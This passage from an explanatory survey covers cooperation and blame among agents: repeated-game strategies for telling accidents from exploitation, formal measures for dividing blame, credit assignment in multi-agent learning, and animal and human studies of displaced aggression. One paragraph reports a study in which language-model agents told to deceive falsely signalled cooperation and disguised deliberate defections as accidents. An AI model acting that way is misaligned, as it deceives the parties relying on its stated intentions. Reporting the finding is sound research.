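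This kind of punishment tends to end by itself when the partner always cooperates, because selfish play raises the agent's reward back above the threshold. If the partner uses the same method, the punishment lowers its reward and could make it retaliate. In the experiments, though, pairs of reward-based agents mostly kept cooperating.

### Judging the action instead of the outcome

The same two researchers had already developed a method that judges the partner's actions, and *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) gives a revised account of it. Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates one set of futures that starts with the partner's real action and another that starts with the cooperative action. The difference in the partner's average reward between the two sets is its estimated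 gain from deviating, which the agent adds to a running total. When the total crosses a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation.

This counterfactual comparison protects partners that act unusually but do no harm, because their estimated gain averages zero. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared agents that use it with "grim" agents, which defect permanently after any departure from the move they expected. In Coins, a grid game, an agent earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Two action-judging agents averaged 63 points each, and two pure cooperators averaged 68. Two grim agents averaged only 2, the same as two constant defectors, because they treated harmless deviations as defection.

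Peysakhovich and Lerer then compared the two methods in a version of the video game Pong, where a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. In a risky variant, the opponent loses 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The average harm is the same, but most defections don't change the victim's reward.

| Agent | Points lost to a defector, ordinary Pong | Points lost to a defector, risky Pong | Partner's gain from cooperating, ordinary Pong | Partner's gain from cooperating, risky Pong |
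|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 18.4 | 23.6 | −12.3 | −12.8 |
| Judges by its own reward | 4.6 | 12.2 | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| Judges the partner's actions | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The losses are relative to what the agent would have got by defecting throughout. In games of 1,000 steps, the reward-based agent often detected exploitation too late in the risky variant, and partners did better by cheating it. The measured failure was missed exploitation rather than false accusation. Against copies of themselves in risky Pong, the reward-based agents averaged −0.2 points and the action-judging agents averaged −3.6. The action-judging agents may have scored lower because errors in the simulated gains led to some unnecessary punishment.

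An agent cannot judge actions it cannot see, and the simulations require a lot of computation and accurate predictions. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents need to combine evidence from both actions and rewards. They illustrate the difference with a game in which one person picks a die to decide how to split some money. If a die that usually gives an even split gives an unfair one, a reward-based agent counts the person as a defector, while an agent that judges the choice of die does not.

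### Waiting for a second offence

Another way to separate accidents from intentions is to check whether a surprising move is repeated. Au and Nau's program learns rules that describe its partner's recent behaviour, such as "cooperates after both cooperated". When a move breaks a rule, the program counts the violation but continues for a while as if the rule still held. A move that fits the rule resets the count. If the count passes a limit, the program infers that the partner's behaviour has changed.

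Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a 2005 tournament with 165 programs, in which one move in ten went wrong. The best version tolerated four violations in a row. This patience was useful because accidents happen in succession more often than one might expect. They calculated that a game of 200 rounds has an 84 per cent chance of containing two consecutive accidents and a 16 per cent chance of containing three. Their best version came third, behind two programs whose teammates deliberately gave them points, while tit-for-tat came 33rd.

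An opponent can also exploit the program's slowness to retaliate. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that plays tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defects without provocation. Their program cannot distinguish these defections from accidents.

### False accusation and missed exploitation

An invented example shows the effect of changing the punishment threshold. Suppose an agent sees only whether each round went well or badly for it. With an honest partner, 10 per cent of rounds go badly by chance, and with an exploiter, 30 per cent do. After 20 rounds, the agent punishes its partner if the number of bad rounds has reached a threshold.

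| Bad rounds needed for punishment | Honest partners punished | Exploiters missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 4% |
| 4 | 13% | 11% |
| 5 | 4% | 24% |
| 6 | 1% | 42% |

No threshold makes both errors rare. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how common exploiters are. If one partner in twenty is an exploiter, an agent that punishes after five bad rounds will still punish slightly more innocent partners than exploiters. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* finds a similarly sharp trade-off between cooperating reliably and avoiding exploitation in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

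More evidence reduces both errors. If the agent waits 100 rounds and punishes if at least 20 were bad, it accuses 0.2 per cent of honest partners and misses 0.9 per cent of exploiters. But by then an exploiter has given it about 30 bad rounds, compared with about 10 from an honest partner.

### Forgiveness among agents that learn

Mahadew and Shock built an agent that estimates its partner's hidden intention from the moves it sees. Suppose one move in ten goes wrong, and the agent is 95 per cent sure that its partner means to cooperate. If the partner then defects, the chance that this was an accident is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 68 per cent. If the agent had been only 80 per cent sure, the chance would be 31 per cent. Whether a defection justifies forgiveness or retaliation can therefore depend on how much the agent trusted its partner beforehand.

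When two of these agents played each other, they cooperated well if accidents were rare. As the accident rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, mutual cooperation fell to about a quarter of rounds. According to Mahadew and Shock's analysis, the agents could still recognise accidents. With up to two defections forgiven in every five rounds, the calculated rate of false accusation was only 2.7 per cent at the higher accident rate. But each agent had learned from earlier retaliation to expect more hostility, and the other really had become more hostile, so accurate inference did not stop a feud that had already begun.

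They also report that the agent that infers intentions consistently does better against tit-for-tat than a similar agent that ignores them. The size of this advantage is uncertain. In their tuning runs, the selected versions of both agents scored 2.57 points a round at 10 per cent noise, even though only the agent that inferred intentions knew the true accident rate.

Agents can also learn how forgiving to be. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents that repeatedly adjusted how likely they were to cooperate after a partner cooperated and after it defected. Every population first became almost completely unforgiving, because most agents did not yet reward cooperation enough to make it worthwhile. If all agents learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. If their speeds varied enough, the slow learners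 were still reciprocating cooperation when forgiveness had almost disappeared. This made cooperation worthwhile, and the population moved to generous tit-for-tat.

Some agents can also explain themselves. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma 3, a fairly small language model, played 30 rounds with one move in ten going wrong. Agents told only to maximise their payoff returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent of the time with them, because messages let an agent announce its intentions.

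Agents instructed to deceive also exploited the messages. They defected after 84 per cent of their signals that they would cooperate, and some passed off deliberate defections as accidents. Their partners in the two-player game could respond by refusing to cooperate, but in a four-player game with a shared resource, the others could not withhold its benefits from one free-rider. A single deceiver among three benevolent agents in that game earned 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them.

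## Formal measures of how much blame each agent deserves

In the repeated games above, an agent usually had only one partner to blame. With several agents, an investigator needs a standard for dividing the blame. An invented example shows how the main standards differ. A store holds food worth 10, which rain would spoil. Agent A should shut one door and agent B the other. Both carelessly leave their doors open, and rain ruins the food. Agent C is nearby but cannot reach either door.

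How much blame each agent deserves can depend on the layout of the building. If a store has two doors, one behind the other, rain gets in and does damage only when both are open. If the doors are side by side, one open door is enough.

### Changing one action at a time

The simplest standard is the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test. It changes one agent's action and nothing else. In the double-door store, either A or B alone could have saved the food, so the test assigns 10 to each, a total of 20 for a loss of 10. In the two-entrance store, neither alone could have saved it, so both get 0, although their carelessness ruined the food. C gets 0 in both stores.

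The test also doesn't depend on whether an agent behaved properly. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a real accident in which a driver braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit the car from behind. The lorry would not have hit the car if the car's driver had kept going, so under the test both drivers are to blame, even though the car's driver obeyed the law.

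Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility. An agent's degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make its action decisive. In the double-door store, A's action is already decisive, so A's degree is 1. In the two-entrance store, A's action would be decisive only if B's door were shut, so A's degree is 1/2. C's degree is 0 because no such changes would make C's action decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters must switch before a sixth becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

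According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), this measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But the degrees add up to 2 in the double-door store and 1 in the two-entrance store, so they are not shares of a loss.

### What the agent could have known

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

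An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. Suppose A thought there was a 20 per cent chance that B would leave its door open. In the double-door store, A's lapse matters only if B also lapses, so A's degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. In the two-entrance store, A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if B also lapses and 1 if B does not, so A's degree of blame is 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9.

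An agent could escape blame under this rule by staying ignorant. A doctor who never read the warning about a drug may have thought the drug was safe. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow the calculation to use the beliefs the agent should have had.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also take into account how costly it would have been to act better:

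blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

δ is how much more likely the agent's action made the bad outcome, compared with the alternative. N is now a number larger than any possible cost, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. If the agent had several alternatives, its blameworthiness is the highest score that any of them gives. With the same beliefs as before, A's δ is 0.2 in the double-door store and 0.8 in the two-entrance store. If shutting the door costs A 1 and N is 4, A's blameworthiness falls to 0.15 in the double-door store and 0.6 in the two-entrance store.

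This formula gives every agent almost no blame when each expects the others to cause the bad outcome anyway. If A is 95 per cent sure that B will leave its door open in the two-entrance store, A's δ is only 0.05, and B's may be just as low for the same reason. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) give the example of 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each gets almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern instead start by assessing the whole group's blame, based on what its members could have achieved by coordinating and how much that would have cost. They then divide this blame among the members using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

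### The Shapley value

The Shapley value measures an agent's blame by how much of the loss disappears when that agent corrects its behaviour. The calculation assumes that the agents make their corrections one at a time, and it averages each agent's blame over every possible order.

| Order of correction | Whose correction saves the food in the double-door store | Whose correction saves the food in the two-entrance store |
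|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B |
| A, C, B | A | B |
| B, A, C | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | A |
| C, A, B | A | B |
| C, B, A | B | A |

In both stores, A saves the 10 in three of the six orders, so A's blame is 10 × 3/6 = 5. B's is also 5, and C's is 0.

Friedenberg and Halpern point out that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a group's blame among its agents that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's blame, renaming the agents must not change the shares, and an agent that contributes at least as much as another to every possible group must get at least as much blame.

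C gets 0 only because it could not have prevented the loss. If C could have shut either door of the double-door store, any of the three could have saved the food alone, and each would get 3.33. C would then get as much blame for failing to rescue the food as A and B get for leaving the doors open. To avoid this, an investigator has to decide beforehand that the doors were not C's job. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee member who voted for a good bill still gets a little blame when the bill fails, because she could have put pressure on the others.

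Part of a loss may also be unavoidable. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two vehicles that approach an icy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop the first vehicle 20 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. If both had braked, they would still have crashed 12 per cent of the time.

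- **First vehicle:** ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- **Second vehicle:** ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither vehicle. The first vehicle gets more blame because its brakes would have worked better, although both drove the same way.

### Five methods compared

In their 2021 comparison, Triantafyllou and colleagues studied teams that share one reward and act over many steps. They measured a team's shortfall as the expected reward from the best joint policy minus the expected reward from the team's actual policies. They also calculated how much of the shortfall each group of agents could have recovered by changing its own policies while the other agents kept theirs.

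They then listed properties that a fair method should have. The total blame should not exceed the shortfall, and should ideally equal it. No group should get more blame than the part of the shortfall it could have recovered. Agents that contribute equally should get equal blame, and agents that contribute nothing should get none. An agent should not get more blame for switching to a policy that improves the team's result.

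Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the counterfactual test, the Shapley value and three other methods. "Max-efficient rationality" assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have recovered. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives equal weight to every group that an agent could join, instead of to every order in which agents could join. "Average participation", which Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced, divides the amount that each group could have recovered equally among the members who make a difference to some group, then averages over all groups.

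One test used four agents that always made the wrong choice. In different versions, between one and four of them had to choose correctly for the team to succeed. The formulas give these totals, as percentages of the shortfall:

| Agents that must choose correctly | Counterfactual test | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
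| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 150% | 73% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 150% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

The Banzhaf index can assign too much blame in total because its weights do not make the agents' shares add up to the shortfall. If at least two of four agents must choose correctly to avoid the shortfall, an agent is decisive when exactly one of the other three has switched to the correct choice. This holds for three of the eight possible groups of the other agents, so each agent is assigned 3/8 of the shortfall, and the four together are assigned 150 per cent of it.

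The Shapley value always assigns blame that adds up to the team's shortfall, but it can blame an agent more for improving the team's result. Suppose A and B earn 10 if both go to a large pile of apples, 2 if both go to a small one, and nothing if they split up. B always goes to the small pile. If A goes to the large pile, the team earns 0, and A's Shapley blame is 1 while B's is 9. If A follows B to the small pile, the team earns 2, but A's blame rises to 4. Neither agent can then improve the result alone, so the formula divides the shortfall of 8 equally.

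Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this problem if it also assigns the whole shortfall, treats equal contributors equally and gives non-contributors no blame. Average participation drops the requirement to assign the whole shortfall. In the two-agent apple example, it lowers A's blame from 2.3 to 1.3 when A follows B. Average participation guarantees this kind of improvement only while the same agents still make a difference to some group.

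Average participation also, oddly, gives the two careless agents, A and B, less blame when a bystander, C, is included in the calculation, even though C gets no blame. In the double-door store, A and B would get 5 each without C, but they get 4.3 each with C. In the two-entrance store, including C lowers their blame from 1.7 to 1.4.

All these methods require the agents' policies, which an investigator usually has to estimate. When Triantafyllou and colleagues used a single best estimate in the Shapley formula, the result typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the error grew as the policies became more uncertain. A more cautious rule calculates the agent's blame under every plausible set of policies and keeps the lowest figure. They named this principle after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to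 suffer.

The cautious rule never assigns anyone more blame than the original method does, but it assigns less blame as uncertainty grows. Under this rule, the counterfactual test and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was small. Average participation stayed closest to the result it would have given with full information, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total.

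### Finding the cause of one particular loss

The 2021 methods assess average performance, but after a loss, an agent needs to know which actions caused it. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) showed in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that using a leading definition of causation can put the blame on the wrong agent when agents respond to one another.

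In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of a cause lets an investigator change one action while holding others as they were. If the poison stays in the wine and the bodyguard puts the antidote there too, the victim survives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

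Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed a definition under which the bodyguard's action is not part of the cause, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim. The definition also excludes an agent's action if the agent would no longer have had the same information when it acted.

They also revised Chockler and Halpern's measure so that planning a second attempt no longer reduces an agent's responsibility for the first. Suppose an assassin poisons the water and would have made another attempt if the first had not happened. Preventing the death would require two changes, so the original measure halves the assassin's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2. The revised measure keeps it at 1. In simulations of a card game, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility from correcting the errors in the older definitions was between 50 and 112 per cent,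 depending on the scoring method.

Even a perfect record of probabilities may not settle who caused a particular loss. Suppose rain ruins the food half the time when A's door is open and a quarter of the time when it is shut. If the food is ruined while the door is open, the chance that shutting it would have saved the food depends on an assumption that these probabilities cannot confirm. The chance is 50 per cent if every storm that gets past a shut door would also get past an open one. It is 75 per cent if the outcome with the door open is independent of what the outcome would have been with it shut.

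The investigator therefore needs a structural causal model in addition to a simulator that reproduces the probabilities. The causal model is a set of equations that specifies which chance events stay the same when an action changes. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that the choice of causal model can significantly affect the verdict.

Later work has tried to make these calculations faster and easier to interpret. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses tree search to look for causes. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the part of an action's effect that passes through later agents' choices from the part that passes through the environment. This could help assign blame when a harmless action leads to a loss only because another agent responded badly to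 it.

### Using blame to train agents

Blame scores can also help agents learn. Agents trained as a team often receive the same reward, so after the loss at the store, C would receive −10 along with A and B. C might then learn to avoid whatever harmless thing it was doing. A difference reward removes this error by comparing the team's reward, G, with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action:

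difference reward for agent i = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with i's replaced by the default)

If the default is to shut the door, A and B each receive −10 in the double-door store, and C receives 0. In the two-entrance store, all three receive 0, so A and B have no reason to change. A starts to learn only if B happens to shut its door while exploring, because the outcome then depends on whether A shuts its own.

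A badly chosen default can hide a lapse completely. If the default is to do nothing, leaving a door open counts as the default, so A and B receive 0 in both stores. The method also needs a simulator or a known reward function to calculate a reward for something that did not happen.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues avoided the need for a default in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018), which introduced a method known as COMA. It compares an agent's action with the average of the actions the agent might have chosen:

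advantage = Q(s, all actions) − Σ π(u) × Q(s, others' actions, u)

Q is an estimate of the team's future reward in situation s, made by a central network during training. The sum covers every action u available to the agent, weighted by π(u), the probability that the agent takes it. Suppose B's door is open in the double-door store, and A leaves its door open half the time. The average Q is then −5, so A scores −5 for leaving its door open and +5 for shutting it. C scores 0 whatever it does.

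COMA's scores are only as accurate as its network's estimates. Suppose C is equally likely to stand in two places and the loss is 10 in either case, but the network wrongly predicts a loss of 8 for the place C did not choose. The average is then −9, so C scores −1 instead of 0 and is blamed for a loss it could not affect.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, studied robots that do no harm alone but cause problems together, for example by blocking a corridor with large shelves. Their method, RECON, first asks how much each robot could have reduced the joint penalty. It then converts the answers into penalties for individual robots:

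b = ½ × (largest possible penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty the robot could have achieved)

robot's penalty = current penalty × b / (sum of b for all robots)

The formula also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Every robot's score includes the largest possible penalty, so a bystander gets some of the blame. If the largest possible penalty is 10, A and B each score 10 and C scores 5 in the double-door store, and their penalties are 4, 4 and 2. In the two-entrance store, each robot's penalty is 3.33. Under RECON, C would therefore learn to avoid a harmless situation, although the damage is limited because the robots put their assigned tasks first.

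The method still reduced side effects in practice. In a test with two real robots, harmful states made up 40.33 per cent of the states encountered without correction, 10.33 per cent with an extended version of RECON, and 38.86 per cent with a version of difference rewards. The comparison between the two methods is weaker than it looks, because the difference-rewards version measured each outcome against the worst one the robot could have caused, rather than against a default. The extended RECON also learned to predict penalties in new situations, so the blame formula may not account for the whole improvement. RECON needs a model of the side effects, and it cannot penalise harm that the model leaves out.

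Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, trained an agent to avoid causing harm even when the harm would have happened anyway. The agent receives a reward of 10 for camping in a safe place or 20 for camping where its campfire will burn down the forest. If the campfire doesn't burn the forest down, an arsonist eventually will, and either fire brings a penalty of 100. An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning camps in the unsafe place because its total reward there is −80, compared with −90 in the safe place.

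The simple counterfactual test fails here, as it does for the two-entrance store, because either culprit alone is enough to cause the loss. Herlau's method uses Halpern and Pearl's definition to find all the actual causes of the fire. It then estimates how much the agent's own action hastened each cause and scales the penalty by that amount. The trained agent gave itself a blame score of 0.989 for a fire it started and 0.002 for one the arsonist started, and it chose the safe place. When its actions sometimes had no effect, the scores were 0.741 and 0.016.

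The method relies on a causal diagram that the designer draws in advance, so it cannot identify a culprit missing from the diagram. The test included only one learning agent and one simple decision, so it does not show whether the method would work for several agents that learn together.

Mu and Najib approach that problem by calculating stable strategies for agents that weigh their responsibility for a bad outcome against their reward. For example, an agent might accept a slower journey to reduce its share of responsibility for a possible crash. The calculation requires a complete model of the game, including every action and its probable effects, which is rarely available outside a simulation. People who trace failures in teams of language-model agents often have little more than a log.

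## Animal and human experiments on frustration and displaced aggression

To use the formulas for dividing blame, an investigator must ask what each agent contributed to a loss. Animals and people often attack before anyone has done this, and sometimes when they already know that the target is innocent. Psychologists have studied such attacks since the 1930s, and for much of that time they have disagreed about whether a blocked goal or an unpleasant feeling triggers them.

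### The frustration-aggression hypothesis and its revisions

John Dollard and four colleagues at Yale University proposed the frustration-aggression hypothesis in 1939. By frustration they meant interference with behaviour directed at a goal. They claimed that aggression always presupposes frustration, and that frustration always leads to some form of aggression. One of the five, Neal Miller, corrected the second claim in 1941. He argued that frustration creates an urge towards several kinds of response, and that aggression is only one of them. A person who misses a train may shout at the guard, but may also look up the next train or go home.

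In 1989, Leonard Berkowitz revised frustration-aggression theory so that the blocked goal was no longer central. In his version, a frustration leads to aggression only to the extent that it feels bad, and pain or heat can have the same effect without blocking any goal. *Chewing on It Can Chew You Up* (Bushman, Bonacci and colleagues, 2005) describes how, in this model, an unpleasant feeling prompts tendencies to fight and to flee. The tendency to fight is linked in memory with angry feelings and aggressive thoughts, so activating one activates the others.

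The theories also differ about who gets attacked. Miller's 1941 correction did not change this part of the hypothesis, but in 1948 he added the idea that an urge to attack one target spreads to others that resemble it.

| Theory | What starts the attack | Most likely target |
|---|---|---|
| Dollard and colleagues | A blocked goal | The source of the frustration, or a safer substitute if attacking the source would bring punishment |
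| Miller | A blocked goal, if aggression wins out over other responses | The source, or someone who resembles it if fear protects the source |
| Berkowitz | An unpleasant feeling, whatever produced it | Anyone within reach, especially someone already disliked |

Dollard's and Miller's theories both require the attacker to have some idea of who blocked its goal, since otherwise it could neither prefer nor fear that target. Berkowitz's theory does not require this.

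### Rats, pigeons and mice

In 1962 Roger Ulrich and Nathan Azrin put pairs of rats in a chamber and passed electric shocks through its metal floor. The rats fought each other, although nobody had trained them to. Most shocks led to a fight in a small chamber, but few did in a much larger one. Shocked rats also made attacking movements towards guinea pigs, which did not fight back, but not towards inanimate objects.

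The cage-mate had nothing to do with the shock, so it was a scapegoat by the working test for scapegoating, but the shocked rat probably did not blame it. A rat that blamed its cage-mate would have as much reason to attack when the cage-mate was not shocked, yet fights were much rarer when the experimenters shocked only one of the two. When they put a rat from a pair that seldom fought with one from a pair that fought often, the new pair often fought little. The cage-mate's movements apparently help to set off the fight.

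Pain is a harm in itself, so the loss of an expected reward is closer to what happens to a program whose apples stop coming. Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake (1966), in *Extinction-induced aggression*, studied this loss in pigeons. The pigeons learned to peck a key while periods of food alternated with periods of extinction, in which no food came. When the food stopped, they attacked a nearby pigeon. Some attacked a stuffed model of a pigeon instead.

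*Avian Emotions* quotes the original paper's description of strong pecks at the other bird's head and throat, especially around the eyes, which often pulled out feathers and bruised the skin. Later experimenters got pigeons to attack a projected picture of a pigeon and their own reflection in a mirror.

Azrin and colleagues ruled out several explanations:

- **Competition:** pigeons reared without company attacked too, so they had not learned from earlier contests over food.
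- **Lost effort:** the attacks came whether or not the pigeon had been required to peck for its food.
- **Accidental reward:** food had not happened to follow earlier attacks in a way that taught the birds to repeat them.
- **The sight of food:** seeing and hearing a delivery was not enough, and a pigeon attacked only if it had eaten the food.

Attacks lasted longer after more food deliveries and grew shorter as time passed since the last delivery. Pigeons that had eaten their fill beforehand attacked less.

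The effect of the number of deliveries is what one would expect if attack depended on how far the reward fell short of the pigeon's prediction. Suppose a pigeon starts with an estimate of 0, each feeding is worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. After five feedings its estimate is 0.41, so the first missed feeding falls short by 0.41. After twenty feedings the shortfall is 0.88. Each missed feeding then lowers the estimate, and attacks would fade with it. The resemblance is suggestive, but other explanations fit the same facts. For instance, each meal might leave the bird more excited for a while. When food stops, rats respond faster on the old task for a time and also become more likely to attack. The faster responding subsides first and the attacks subside afterward, which would fit a general state of arousal.

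The pigeons could have behaved this way without working out who stopped the food, and they are unlikely to have blamed a stuffed bird. But the experiment could not have detected blame, because each pigeon had only one target and no visible culprit. To test for it, an experimenter would need to give the pigeon two neighbours, let it see one of them cut off the food, and record which one it attacked. Older observations of primates are a little closer to such a test. According to *Frustrative nonreward*, monkeys and chimpanzees that lost a promised banana, or got something worse in its place, attacked humans, objects and other animals. Retaliation could explain an attack on a person who had just taken the banana away, but not an attack on an object.

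Mice are more selective in their displaced aggression than the pigeon experiments would suggest. *Aggression is not blind* describes a procedure in which a strange male is placed in another male's home cage, inside a transparent tube with small holes. The resident can see, hear and smell the intruder but cannot reach it. In many species, such an encounter makes an animal more aggressive towards the next one it meets. Neuroscience News' *Choose Your Battles* (2025) reports that this happened in the mouse experiments only if the male behind the barrier was unfamiliar or the two had no clear ranking between them. The provoker's identity therefore affects whether a mouse attacks another mouse, although the attacker need not hold its victim responsible.

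### People who cannot hit back

Human experiments on displaced aggression usually begin with someone insulting or punishing the participant, who cannot retaliate. The participant then gets a chance to harm another person. Amy Marcus-Newhall and three colleagues combined the existing experiments in a meta-analysis in 2000. Later papers give the average effect as 0.54 or 0.55 standard deviations, which Bushman and colleagues call moderate. If aggression scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a provoked participant would treat the innocent person more harshly than an unprovoked one would about 65 per cent of the time.

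Marcus-Newhall and her colleagues found more displaced aggression when the participant met the target in an unpleasant setting, as Berkowitz would expect, and when the target resembled the provoker, as Miller would expect. They found less of it after stronger provocation, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which frustration builds up and is then released on someone else. One explanation is that an ordinary stranger seems pleasant by contrast with a very unpleasant provoker.

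The typical target of displaced aggression in daily life has done something to provoke it. *Kicking the (Barking) Dog Effect* takes its title from a man whose boss berates him and who kicks his dog when it greets him at home. The dog's barking is a minor provocation. *Gangs, displaced, and group-based aggression* (2023) defines displaced aggression as more aggression than the target's own provocation warrants. This definition matches the part of the working test that covers minor contributors punished far beyond their share.

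Psychologists call the minor offence a trigger. In their first experiment, Bushman and colleagues gave 42 students four minutes to solve 15 hard anagrams while loud Stravinsky played. The experimenter then told each student that the result was very poor and that repeating the test would waste his time. For the next 25 minutes, some students wrote about themselves, including why people treat them the way they do, while others wrote about neutral things such as the layout of a post office. A third group recalled happy events.

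Finally, the students watched a research assistant read out quiz questions and rated her for a paid job she supposedly wanted. For half of them, she read too fast, mispronounced names and mixed up the answers. Among these students, those who had been dwelling on themselves rated her more harshly than those who had been distracted. In a later experiment, the effect still appeared after an eight-hour gap, although earlier research suggests that anger normally fades within about ten minutes if people don't dwell on it.

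Bushman and colleagues also describe earlier work in which an assistant's incompetence increased aggression in provoked participants but had no effect on unprovoked ones. In their account, an insult makes people more likely to see a later clumsy act as deliberate. The pattern has not been consistent. In *Kicking the (Barking) Dog Effect*, provocation and a trigger each increased aggression, but combining them had no reliable effect beyond the two separate ones.

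#### Bystanders who watched

*The Effect of Bystander Features on Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations* reports two experiments with boys in Chinese reform schools, mostly aged 13 or 14. Each boy first played a reaction-time game against opponent A, who could punish him with white noise at 70 or 105 decibels. He could not retaliate. A chose the louder noise on 20 per cent of trials in the mild condition and 80 per cent in the strong condition. The boy then played a different opponent, and this time only he could punish. In the first experiment, with 68 boys, this opponent was either a new player or one who had watched the earlier game. In the second, with 72 boys, the opponent had always watched and had rated the boy's performance either 8 or 2 out of 9. All the opponents were simulated.

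| Opponent the boy could punish | Loud noise chosen after mild provocation | Loud noise chosen after strong provocation |
|---|---|---|
| New player (first experiment) | 29% | 34% |
| Had watched (first experiment) | 43% | 57% |
| Had watched and rated him well (second experiment) | 35% | 58% |
| Had watched and rated him badly (second experiment) | 54% | 61% |

The boys gave more punishment to someone who had watched, even after mild provocation. The low rating affected punishment after mild provocation but had almost no effect after strong provocation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a trigger worked only on people who were already angry. Stronger provocation also led to more displaced aggression in this experiment, contrary to the trend in the meta-analysis. Every group of boys was provoked, so it is unclear how much of the punishment was a response to A.

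The researchers suggest that a boy may feel humiliated in front of a witness, or may take the witness's silence as approval of what A did. A humiliated boy who punishes the nearest target is displacing aggression. But if he punishes the witness because he thinks the witness sided with A, he is retaliating, based on a mistaken or exaggerated view of the witness's guilt. Evidence that the witness had objected should then calm him, but the experiment did not include such evidence.

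A statistical analysis in the same paper traces the aggression to hostile attribution, the tendency to read harm as intended. The boys answered the questions about hostility after playing A and before playing the next opponent, so their scores probably reflect how hostile they thought A was and are weak evidence of whether they blamed the witness. The numbers are also suspect. The same research team reported matching estimates from a separate experiment on 31 other pupils, 0.19 for the path through perceived hostility and 0.07 for the direct path, with an identical interval around the direct-path estimate. Two different samples would hardly ever agree so closely, so a copying error seems likely.

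*Emotional Regulation of Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether attacking an innocent player makes people feel better. When strongly provoked, pupils reported a better mood after punishing the next opponent, but when mildly provoked, their mood did not change. In a second experiment, 65 strongly provoked pupils had to choose either the quieter noise or the louder one throughout. Bad feelings fell in both groups, but good feelings rose only among those who gave the quieter noise.

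Lin and colleagues conclude that displaced aggression regulates emotion, but their design can't separate this effect from simple relief. Before the pupils reported their mood a second time, they had spent a whole stage of the game safe from loud noise, and there was no comparison group that spent that stage without punishing anyone. The pupils' bad feelings fell regardless of how harshly they punished, as we would expect if relief were the cause.

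#### Unfair institutions

People may be unable to punish an institution that treats them unfairly. Fan and Gong surveyed 1,109 Chinese university students about how unfair they found the country's institutions and how they behave when angry. Students who scored one point higher on perceived unfairness, on a five-point scale, scored 0.39 points higher on taking anger out on people of lower status. They were no more likely to report protesting against those in charge.

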